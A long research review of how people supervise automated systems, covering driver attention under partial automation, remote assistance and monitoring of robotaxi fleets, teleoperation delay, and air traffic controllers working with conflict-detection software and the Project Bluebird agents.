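Trials suggest that drivers become less attentive as they get used to the automation. In an early trial, 20 volunteers drove for a month, some with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a level 2 system, and others with adaptive cruise control alone, which manages speed but does not steer. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. By then they were also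 more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

A later trial gave 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes three groups, who used successive versions of the software. All three ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than off. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, who drove a lot on highways, were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, even though their cars had updated reminders. The researchers had not expected this, according to *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. They could not attribute the differences between groups to the software because they had also changed how they recruited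 people.

The clearest evidence about alarms comes from a trial of Tesla's Autopilot. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month, with software from 2021 and 2022. The system inferred attention only from force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did not respond, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

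Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and only 72 reminders escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the alarm became unpleasant. In the seconds around each alert, they spent more time looking away and doing other things than they had at first.

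About half of the reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough. Drivers learn from such reminders that they have to nudge the wheel. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla user described forgetting "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, and losing access to the system. Another found it hard to show that a hand was on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

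These results can also support a case for alarms. Drivers quickly changed the behaviour that the sensor measured, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that stronger safeguards could teach safer habits. Later camera-based systems that measure attention more closely might therefore improve it more, though the test-track crashes suggest a limit. The trial could not show whether the Tesla drivers ended the month safer or less safe, because it had only 14 drivers and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Shorter lapses carry less risk than long ones, but IIHS points out that very frequent short lapses leave little useful attention between them.

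Another approach is to keep the driver steering, and some cars do this by allowing small corrections within the lane without switching off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey relied on owners' predictions of their own behavior, and more cautious people may have chosen those cars.

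### When warnings and training work

Drivers do much better when the car detects the problem and warns them. In related test-track experiments, no driver crashed when a more automated car asked them to take over before the same kind of obstacle. According to earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues, a warning of less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and about ten seconds is adequate. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors, or radio links between vehicles, over new kinds of alarm. However, a longer warning helps only with problems the car can detect, and the Volvo on the test track did not detect the garbage bag.

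Training can also help, at least when it teaches drivers to recognise visible signs that the automation will fail. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify situations in which the automation would predictably fail. They changed where they looked as such a failure approached, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when a failure came without warning signs. Because all 16 were trained, the experiment shows that trained drivers can use such signs, but not how much the training helped.

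The Volvo drivers also had training, and 16 of the 60 who received it crashed. Timing is one likely reason for the difference. Most of them attended the class between a day and two weeks before the drive, then spent half an hour in the car without encountering any of the limitations they had heard about. In the second Volvo experiment, the car did fail earlier, drifting into the next lane after 15 minutes. Six of that experiment's 16 drivers did not correct it, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. Practice with one kind of failure may therefore do little to prepare people for another, while repeated takeovers within one experiment, often in very similar situations, make people about a second faster.

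Of the 76 Volvo drivers, 55 avoided the obstacle with three seconds' clear view and no warning, so a human supervisor can add safety in such a case. This is hard to design for, because nobody knows in advance which quarter of drivers will wait for the car to act.

### What applies to a remote supervisor

The problem of expectation applies most directly to remote assistance. A remote assistant who has confirmed hundreds of crossings at dark junctions without incident may look at a cyclist in the video and assume that the car will brake. Because that assumption is usually correct, the division of work is harder for the assistant to remember than it was for the Volvo drivers, whom the researchers had told to intervene whenever necessary.

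The loss of attention over 40 minutes applies to people who continuously monitor a remote vehicle. It is less relevant to assistants who wait for calls, because their situation is closer to a takeover request. They are probably faster than drivers in some respects, since they answer requests all day and expect the next one. But their handling time can't be estimated from the average of 2.72 seconds, because a driver who has been present for the whole trip needs only to make a first movement. An assistant starts with an unfamiliar street and isn't finished until the car has a usable answer.

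A remote supervisor also cannot feel the car brake or drift, and is in no danger from a mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in simulators may react less urgently than drivers on the road because they sense little risk. This is a reason to distrust simulator results about drivers, but it may make the results more relevant to remote assistants, who also sit safely in front of a screen.

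None of these experiments required a person to switch from one car's problem to another's. A company could check its assistants by occasionally sending them a recorded request in which the car's proposed action is wrong and counting how many approve it. It would learn more this way than by watching them with a camera, because the Volvo experiments give little reason to treat eyes on the screen as proof of understanding.

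## Experiments with one operator and many vehicles

Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, report that estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. They attribute much of the disagreement to experiments that mixed two jobs, watching vehicles and solving their problems. A person who only has to notice that a car is stuck can supervise more cars than one who must also work out how to free it.

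### From drones to road vehicles

In the simulated missions Cummings and Mitchell used for their work on waiting times, one person supervised four highly automated drones and had a limited time to destroy a set of targets. The software provided one of four levels of help, and plans changed either often or seldom. Management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy friendly targets most often. An arrangement that keeps vehicles moving can therefore also allow more of the worst errors. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment couldn't show at what number performance would fall. Later work by Cummings and other colleagues put the limit at four or five vehicles in one study and up to 12 in another. In both studies, the vehicles largely flew themselves.

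Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested the problem-solving job on roads. In their simulator, 23 people guided one to four automated cars through motorway roadworks. Participants chose each car's path, and the cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and the participant had two minutes to deal with them. Participants could guide only one car at a time and watch one other.

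| Requests at once | Workload (20-point scale) | Distance from lane centre, compared with one request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | – |
| 2 | 7.8 | 17% more |
| 3 | 8.9 | 34% more |
| 4 | 9.5 | 25% more |

The workload scores come from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate such things as mental demand, effort and frustration. Steering became somewhat less accurate with more than one car, but the effect on waiting times was clearer. As the number of requests rose, stopped cars waited longer for attention and participants missed more requests.

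Colley and colleagues suggest one to three simultaneous requests as a workable range. They also report that people were most satisfied with two, but this is doubtful because two requests scored higher than one on a satisfaction scale where, by their description, lower is better. The range applies only to requests that arrive together, so one person could serve a much larger fleet if its cars seldom needed help at the same time.

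Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested monitoring alone in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*. Their 24 participants watched three, five, seven and nine simulated cars on a large screen, spending 15 minutes on each number. Each car appeared as a video from its front camera and stopped from time to time for traffic lights, congestion or passengers. About once every ten minutes, each car also made a longer stop designed to tempt the participant to call for help. With nine cars, that meant almost one such stop a minute. Participants who called for help passed the car to an imaginary colleague and never had to solve its problem themselves.

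Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With only three, participants tended to micromanage and called for help when the car didn't need it. The paper's abstract says that people coped with temporary increases to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably". These accounts could both be true if the drop varied too much among the 24 participants to be statistically significant. Under either account, nine cars is a poor choice for a whole shift.

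The participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. If each car needs 13 seconds of attention every ten minutes, the fan-out formula allows one person about 47 cars. In the experiment, the best range was five to seven, because watching takes effort even when no car needs help. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* therefore has little bearing on Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles to each assistant, since those assistants wait for calls. It is more relevant to commercial proposals for one person to supervise over 30 vehicles. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation, contrasts those proposals with evidence of fragmented attention. One person could hardly watch all 30 vehicles, so the cars would have to detect their own problems.

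China limits each remote safety officer to three vehicles, the group size at which the Coventry participants intervened too readily. That doesn't make the limit too strict, because failing to make a necessary call may leave a car in a dangerous place, which is worse than wasting a colleague's time with an unnecessary one.

### Why joining a scene takes time

An assistant who opens a request has to work out where the car is, what the surrounding traffic is doing, who has right of way, what maneuver the car has planned and why it stopped. Someone who has been riding in the car already knows most of this.

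*Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario in which a car asks a remote assistant for clearance to continue because buildings are reflected in a puddle on the road. The assistant must see the puddle, recognise the shapes in it as reflections and conclude that the road ahead is clear. These steps correspond to the usual three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A mistake at one level carries over to the next, so an assistant who takes the reflection for a wall will conclude that the road is blocked, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

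Schrank and colleagues tested a workplace with seven screens on 34 people who had the professional background that German law requires of a technical supervisor. Participants also did a memory task to simulate the mental load of helping other vehicles. They still understood the scenes well enough and resolved them quickly. But the memory task didn't require them to switch from one traffic scene to another, so the result is better evidence about general workload than about switching between vehicles.

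The Coventry average of 13 seconds is one measurement of how long it takes to assess a scene, but some of that time was probably deliberate waiting. Participants knew that most stops ended by themselves, and the display gave a warning only after a car had stood still for ten seconds. The measured time also ended with a call for help, before anyone had worked out an answer.

In a 2017 experiment, Lu, Coster and de Winter measured more directly how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene when they return to it. Their 34 participants watched animated clips lasting between one and 20 seconds, then placed the surrounding cars on a plan view and estimated their relative speeds. Participants got no better at placing the cars after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. An assistant needs those speeds to judge whether a gap is long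 enough to cross. Understanding a busy junction could therefore take 20 seconds, a third of the one-minute handling time assumed in the staffing example, before the assistant chooses and sends an answer.

Remote operators often ask for a wider view. In a Swedish project that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and had to assist in five events. They complained that they couldn't see all round the truck and didn't know when it could take over again. But Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that people understood a remote driving scene less well when they were shown a rear view as well as the front view. In another of her experiments, people who watched 360-degree video chose a response faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen. How a workstation presents the surroundings may therefore matter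 more than how many cameras it shows.

### Delay and poor video in remote driving

Remote driving adds a delay before the driver sees what is happening on the road, and another before the car responds to the driver's commands. Engineers often quote 300 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time.

The 300-millisecond delay quoted as a safe limit goes back to a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove remotely with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises the results. A delay of 150 milliseconds did no significant harm. At 300, driving clearly deteriorated on hard tasks such as steering between pylons, although people often coped with simple or slow manoeuvres. In a 2019 conference talk, *Measuring the Feasibility of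 Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier nevertheless called 300 milliseconds "tolerable" and turned it into a technical requirement, subtracting 50 for the car's sensors and controls to set a maximum of 250. Other researchers have found harm above 170 milliseconds or accepted 500 for easy tasks at low speed.

Some of this spread arises because researchers measure delay from different starting points. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay to a simulated remote drive, then found that their equipment already took 413 milliseconds to show a driver the result of turning the wheel. The total delay in their "300 millisecond" condition was therefore about 700 milliseconds.

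The 25 participants drove through situations that automated cars often can't handle, such as a malfunctioning railway crossing, at average speeds of about 20 to 23 km/h depending on the delay and video quality. Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent with the longer added delay as with the shorter one. But crashes were rare, and the data are consistent with anything from a 31% reduction to more than a sevenfold increase, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the extra delay caused crashes. Drivers made more steering corrections with the longer delay, and they rated mental demand and effort higher in the worst condition than in the best.

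Trautmannsheimer and colleagues consider heart measurements a more sensitive sign of overload than such ratings. But their table shows heart rate and the interval between beats both rising with delay, even though the interval should shorten as the heart speeds up. This discrepancy needs explaining before a company uses pulse monitors to decide when a remote driver needs relief.

Video quality has its own effect. With the longer delay, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition when the video link carried 2,000 kilobits a second, but the researchers could not establish that it did at 500. In an earlier experiment that the paper also describes, Hoffmann and colleagues found that heavy compression lengthened reaction times. With milder compression, people thought they were performing worse before any loss was measurable.

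#### Why 300 milliseconds is not a limit for assistance

A remote driver steers continuously from a delayed picture and may turn too far because the result of each correction appears late. A remote assistant doesn't steer, and a delay of 300 milliseconds adds only about 2% to a response that takes 13 seconds.

Under German law, the vehicle must have brought itself to a safe stop before a technical supervisor steps in, and the help must not be time-critical. The American truck developer Aurora describes a similar principle in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a company letter to Senator Markey. In it, Interiano (2026) says that a truck whose request for help goes unanswered should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The letter contains no test results for this design requirement.

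An assistant's answer can be wrong because it comes too late, even over a perfect connection. If the assistant takes 13 seconds to approve a turn across traffic, the gap that justified the turn has gone. Image quality, unlike a fraction of a second's delay, matters in both jobs. An assistant looking at a heavily compressed image of a puddle, for example, may not be able to tell a reflection from an obstacle.

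### Tests of aids

#### Choosing from suggested paths

The most successful aid in these experiments was having the car's software suggest an answer. Colley and colleagues compared three ways of guiding a car: drawing its path with the mouse, placing points for it to follow, and choosing from up to three suggested paths. At the default zoom, getting one car through the road works took at least ten inputs by drawing, seven by placing points and three by choosing. Participants who chose from suggestions missed fewer requests and left cars waiting for less time. Average workload was 6.1 for choosing and 9.7 for drawing. The difference in missed requests was much larger when four cars requested help at once.

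In the study, choosing a suggested path was faster than the point-by-point method and also kept cars closer to the lane centre. But the suggestions always included at least one good path, so the experiment could not show how often a hurried assistant would accept a bad one. The Volvo test-track results give most reason to expect that error. Colley and colleagues recommend keeping the point-by-point method as a fallback when the software has no usable suggestion.

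#### Alerts and explanations

For a stopped car, the Coventry display showed a timer, a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a coloured border that turned amber after ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert for one long stop in each trial, expecting participants to miss more cars that needed help. Instead, participants called for help more often without it, whether the car needed help or not.

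The alert therefore made people more willing to wait, but no better at telling the two kinds of stop apart. Waiting is useful when passengers are getting out and harmful when the car is stuck. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the colour change reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. The evidence is limited because each participant saw only four stops without the alert, always as the last event for that car.

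Messages had a stronger influence. Participants helped the car 92% of the time when it requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. These figures show how closely people followed the messages, but they don't show how much the explanations improved accuracy, because nobody did the task without messages. A supervisor who follows the messages this closely also adds little protection when the car needs help but doesn't request it.

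More than half of the unnecessary calls concerned cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average with no progress updates, and some participants began to suspect a fault. They asked for a view inside the car or updated messages. Either would let them check for themselves whether something was wrong, which the amber border did not.

#### Ranking requests and replaying video

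Red, amber and green borders are a crude way to rank cars by urgency. Colley and colleagues let participants choose the order in which they handled requests, and participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests while working on a car. One participant asked for a display that would switch automatically to the most urgent case. Neither experiment compared a ranked list with an unranked one, so neither can show whether ranking would save time or improve decisions.

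The drone missions give a reason to test such aids before relying on them. One of the four levels of help predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the load. Operators performed worst with this level, apparently because they tried to perfect the schedule for the whole mission instead of dealing with the next few minutes.

Replaying the seconds before a stop might also help, since a Coventry participant said the main things to find out were why the vehicle had stopped and for how long. Neither road experiment included a replay. One drawback is that the live scene would keep changing while the operator watched the replay.

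#### One command for a group

The most ambitious tests of group commands have used military robots. In an article updated in January 2025, IEEE Spectrum reported on an experiment in which one person commanded a large swarm of drones and ground robots. The commander became overloaded mostly when creating several new tactics or checking which vehicles were available to launch. Julie Adams, who led the research, concluded that the number of robots may matter less than researchers had thought.

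This finding supports the idea that an assistant could send one instruction about dark signals to a whole district. The hard part would be composing the instruction and working out which cars it suits. But a swarm shares one mission, while forty robotaxis have forty destinations and may be in each other's way. The finding is also about the commander's workload and does not show that group commands are more accurate than separate ones.

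#### A second person

An operator who passes a hard case to a colleague is free to watch the other cars. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators sharing a set of robots. They found a link between specialisation and performance, and signs that operators who coordinate have spare capacity. They also found that the task and its surroundings limit the benefit of adding operators. Coordination also takes effort, which *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) examines with drones shared between operators.

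The Coventry experiment assumed that the monitor would hand over to a colleague, but it did not simulate this step. In practice, the colleague would not have been watching the scene and would need time to understand it, on top of the 13 seconds the monitor had already taken. A handover could therefore let a team watch more cars but lengthen the wait for each car that needs help. A short note from the monitor on what is wrong might save some of that time.

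### What the participants were spared

Most of these participants were not remote operators. Colley and colleagues' participants were 24 years old on average and had no experience of remote control, and Trautmannsheimer and colleagues recruited mainly at a university. The Coventry participants were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring. Professionals might be faster, but studies that recruit them often have a different purpose. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) had 14 people, most with long experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, try a command-based interface over Zoom. Their comments can improve a design, but a video call is poorly suited to measuring performance under pressure.

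The sessions were also short. Colley and colleagues' trials lasted two minutes and the Coventry trials 15 minutes, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks. The trials ended too soon for the half-hour limit on effective watching to have much effect. Failures were also frequent, which keeps people alert and gives them practice. A monitor who waits three hours for the first stuck car would probably take longer to notice it than one who has just dealt with several. For these reasons, five to seven cars is more likely to be too high a figure for continuous monitoring than too low.

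None of these experiments simulated a city-wide event. In the Coventry videos, each car had a separate problem, and a stuck car didn't delay the others. Colley and colleagues came closest, because their requests arrived together from the same road works and a neglected car caused a traffic jam behind it. But the load never exceeded four cars and lasted only two minutes. In a blackout, the queue would keep growing while assistants worked. It would consist mostly of the same question from different junctions, and some cars would be unable to move until others had. An experiment with a dozen assistants and a few hundred simulated cars could reproduce those conditions and compare ranked requests or group answers with handling each car in order of arrival.

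## Simulator studies and trials in air traffic control

Most participants in the road experiments were new to supervising vehicles. Air traffic controllers are professionals who qualify separately for each block of airspace they handle, and other staff limit how much traffic reaches them. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports that British controllers must also control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. If controllers have trouble supervising software, inexperience is unlikely to be the reason.

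### How a controller keeps aircraft apart

In the airspace between airports, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller follows them on radar and gives pilots *clearances*, which are instructions to change height or heading. If one aircraft has to climb through the height of another that is crossing its path, the controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed, or turn one aircraft behind the other.

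*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard that British trainees learn, which is to *ensure* separation. Each clearance should keep the aircraft safe even if the controller gives no further instruction, the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. For example, a controller can meet this standard by stopping an aircraft's climb 1,000 feet below another aircraft. Letting it climb straight through, with the intention of turning the other aircraft in time, would not meet the standard even if the two missed each other.

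Conflict-detection software predicts flight paths and warns of a *conflict*, where two aircraft are likely to come closer than the minimum separation. Conflict-resolution software also works out which clearance would prevent it. According to Carvell and colleagues, the tools now in service detect conflicts but leave the controller to decide what to do.

### The dilemma of when to step in

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed *free flight*, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would manage by exception, intervening only when necessary. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), tested this role before any such system existed. Four working controllers (with nearly 14 years' experience on average), an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher (who plans and follows flights for an airline) studied mock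 handbook pages of the new rules. They then worked through imagined incidents together with no time limit, using still pictures of a future radar display.

In the incident the paper describes most fully, two streams of traffic are crossing when one aircraft signals that its radio has failed. It has just reported starting a climb, its height readings are no longer reliable, and its collision-avoidance equipment may have failed too. It is heading for its airline's home base but might land sooner.

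Before intervening, the controllers wanted to know the aircraft's height and where it would go. One expected it to head for the nearest suitable airport. Another thought it would fly to the approach and circle there until its expected arrival time, but the pilot doubted this. A written procedure for radio failure didn't resolve the question, because crews don't always follow it. One controller suggested asking the airline, whose engine data might show whether the aircraft was climbing, but this would take a lot of coordination.

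The group then considered four ways to intervene, each weaker than the last:

- Take control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. Others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble" and waste airspace.
- Let pilots keep control but make them announce every manoeuvre first. One controller said he would be too busy with the emergency to listen.
- Take control of only the leading aircraft. Nobody knew what those behind would do, and the controller might steer aircraft into each other's way.
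- Warn the incoming pilots about the silent aircraft. The warning would have little content, since nobody knew where it was going.

Eventually one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another pointed out that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing of an intervention determines what kind is possible. A controller who acts early has to restrict many aircraft, because it isn't yet clear which ones are at risk. That causes delay and extra work, and it is hard to justify to pilots who see no problem. A controller who waits can see which aircraft need help, but by then has time to give detailed instructions to only a few, while others nearby still choose their own paths. Incidents with thunderstorms, turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure produced the same dilemma.

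An alarm doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding when to intervene, since someone still has to set its threshold. A low threshold triggers warnings too early to be very informative, while a high one means the controller takes over a situation that is already getting worse. Experience may not help much either. Controllers who step in early never find out whether the situation would have resolved without them, so they may gradually wait longer until a close call reverses the habit.

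This was one group of four people discussing rules they had just learned, and a group can find an objection to any plan. A controller alone at a live radar screen would have had to pick one. Still, the four could not agree even with unlimited time, which should have made the problem easier. The study is therefore good evidence that the dilemma exists, but it does not show how often the dilemma would lead to an accident.

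Dekker and Woods also distinguish an *anomaly*, which is a disturbance in the traffic, from an *exception*, which is a judgement that whoever is responsible isn't coping with it. The distinction applies to driverless cars. Software can detect an anomaly such as a dark traffic signal fairly easily, but it is harder to measure whether forty robotaxis are coping with it. Dekker and Woods recommend software that continually shows how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that a supervisor can look into the difficulty before the software reaches its limit. In one incident they describe, controllers also found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to direct each one. California's geofencing messages likewise tell driverless cars where not to go.

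### Detecting conflicts when the software fails

Other researchers have measured how well controllers detect conflicts, rather than recording what they say as Dekker and Woods did. In a free-flight simulation with 18 controllers, detection was worse when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it, and worse in heavy traffic than in moderate traffic. In another simulation, controllers reported less workload when monitoring, but they also knew less about where the aircraft were and what the aircraft were doing. They did not notice this change, so a manager who asked them about the new arrangement would have heard only about the lower workload.

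In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers software that warned of conflicts. In the first experiment the software was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In the second the software was unreliable, and when it failed to warn of a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the software.

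Imperfect software can still be better than none. Suppose controllers detect 90 out of 100 conflicts without it. The software detects 98, and controllers who rely on it notice only one of the two it misses. Together they detect 99, even though the controllers' own detection rate for conflicts the software doesn't flag has dropped from 90% to 50%. At these rates, the software would have to miss more than 20 conflicts in 100 before the controllers did better alone. This calculation treats all conflicts as equally serious, and the case for the software would be weaker if it tended to miss the most dangerous ones.

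Highlighting conflicts on the display can help people notice when conflict-resolution software fails. In an experiment with 192 people, some supervised software that resolved conflicts for them, while others also had a tool that highlighted conflicts and near misses. When the resolution software failed but the highlighting still worked, the people with highlighting noticed 23.6 seconds sooner and missed fewer failures. In that time, two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each get more than 6 nautical miles closer, which exceeds the minimum separation. But the benefit depends on the highlighting being correct, and in an operational system both tools might rely on the same faulty flight-path prediction.

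People who were better at detecting conflicts by hand also intervened faster and more accurately when automation failed, although this skill explained only part of the difference in their performance. This is a reason to take the loss of practice seriously. Procter and Rouncefield suggest that controllers who supervise software should rotate between roles and keep controlling traffic themselves. Without such practice, the 14-hour rule would be a weak safeguard if hours spent watching software counted towards it.

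### Advice in the controller's own style

Controllers may also reject correct advice. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, examined whether they would accept advice more readily if it matched the way they solve problems themselves. Part of the work belonged to a project in SESAR, the European Union's research programme on air traffic management.

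Controllers first resolved conflicts in a simulator by hand. Later they saw the same traffic, disguised so that they wouldn't recognise it, with advice that appeared to come from software. Some of this advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, but they also rejected some of them.

One explanation is that controllers aren't consistent. Several clearances may resolve a conflict safely, and a controller may prefer different ones on different days. Another is that controllers judge advice more harshly when they think it comes from a machine. Presenting the same replay as a colleague's suggestion would help to distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the share of advice that controllers accept is a poor measure of its quality.

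Advice matched to a controller's habits is easy to accept, but it doesn't work as a second opinion. If a controller tends to turn aircraft a little late, matched software will suggest late turns, and the controller will probably approve them. Matching therefore seems most useful when a tool is new and controllers are reluctant to try it.

### SESAR's human-AI hybrids

Pham, Ali and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, a paper for SESAR's 2024 research conference. They describe a controller and an AI system that would work as a single unit, without fixed roles. The division of work would change with the situation and each would learn from the other, but the controller would always have the final decision. If an aircraft lost its radio, for example, the software would monitor that aircraft more closely and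 offer the controller suggestions based on similar incidents.

That would have saved the controllers in Dekker and Woods's study some searching, but it would not have told them what the other pilots were about to do. Changing roles also create more of the handovers those controllers found difficult. Pham and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They hope controllers will be able to trust dependable software without constantly overseeing it, but they warn that over-reliance leads people to miss situations that need them. They want the controller to stay fully aware of the traffic, or at least be able to step in promptly. The paper sets out a concept but does not test whether a controller could do either while the software handles the routine work.

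It recommends a backup system that uses a different algorithm or data source and takes over if the first system fails. It also recommends that controllers be able to return to methods that use no AI.

### Project Bluebird

The most detailed recent trials come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The project has built a *digital twin* of UK airspace, a simulation that reproduces how real aircraft fly, and uses it to test software agents that do a controller's job. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers and instructors. Another, Falcon, searches for safe and efficient plans for many aircraft at once.

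Carvell and colleagues gave both agents an adapted version of the exam that NATS trainees take after a five-month basic course. Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen, while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor then gave the final grades.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
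| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed, because a candidate must be satisfactory in every skill. The assessors' comments record no occasion when either agent let two aircraft get too close, but the agents lost marks for not ensuring that aircraft would stay apart. For Hawk, the comments list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Counting only actual losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety record. Similarly, regulators who look only at crashes could miss unsafe driving by a robotaxi fleet.

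The instructors' judgements were reasonably consistent. At least seven of them marked each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by software, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59. They agreed about the software as well as about the trainees. But the exam was easier than the real job. It used a fictional sector, the agents did not have to talk to pilots, and the agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed beforehand.

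In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for the aviation trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS blamed one agent's first failure on a lack of processing power. The agent had to keep up with the exam in real time, so it could not plan as far ahead as its developers wanted. This limit would not explain Hawk's safety grade, since Hawk follows rules and doesn't plan beyond its next clearance.

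#### What controllers made of the agents

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft the agent was taking into account. Falcon also drew its plans for the aircraft involved.

The markings let the controllers work out why an agent was behaving oddly. In one case, Hawk was treating an aircraft as a threat because another was catching up with it. The second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, so it would take five minutes to gain a mile, and the controllers thought the supposed threat had never been relevant. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation.

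Falcon's plans contained more information but were harder to follow. One controller said that Hawk immediately showed what mattered to an aircraft, whereas Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". The controllers also became more negative each time an agent failed to deal early with a pair of aircraft. Seeing more of the agents' reasoning could therefore reduce the controllers' trust, a reasonable reaction given the exam results.

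These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were only watching. A controller responsible for the traffic would have less time to study the markings and might give up on Falcon's plans sooner.

Before an agent advises anyone about real flights, the project team wants to run a *shadow trial*, in which the agent would receive live data and direct digital copies of the aircraft while human controllers handled the real ones. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine Aerospace America that NATS planned this for 2026. In January, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still described it as an aim. The digital twin's first live use, in autumn 2025, was for the more modest task of choosing trainee controllers (NATS, 2026).

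### When software decides across several sectors

Most of these experiments involved one sector at a time, so they show little about supervising software whose decisions cover many sectors. An early Bluebird trial used two. An agent directed recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers directed traffic in the layer above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance. Karp and Iannotta report that the Turing Institute found the results "promising" but give no measurements of workload or missed conflicts.

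Falcon's design suggests why supervision would become harder across several sectors. It starts with the aircraft that affect the selected flight, adds others that affect those, and then plans for the whole group together. The group has a natural limit within one sector, but across several, a controller might see a strange turn caused by an aircraft two sectors away, which that controller isn't following and has no authority to move.

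An older simulation tested ways for a person to plan for several sectors. Planners who also assisted one sector's controller tended to go back to handling immediate traffic, especially under high workload. A separate airspace coordinator did better. This supports keeping the two jobs separate, as air traffic control already does with its shift supervisors.

KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has bought an $875 million tool called SMART, which it will first try at three major airports in the Washington area. SMART advises traffic managers, who plan the overall flow of flights, while controllers still keep the aircraft apart. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company is building SMART, says that a person always decides whether to accept its recommendation. Don Beyer, who represents part of the area in Congress, objects to trying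 an unproven system on his constituents.

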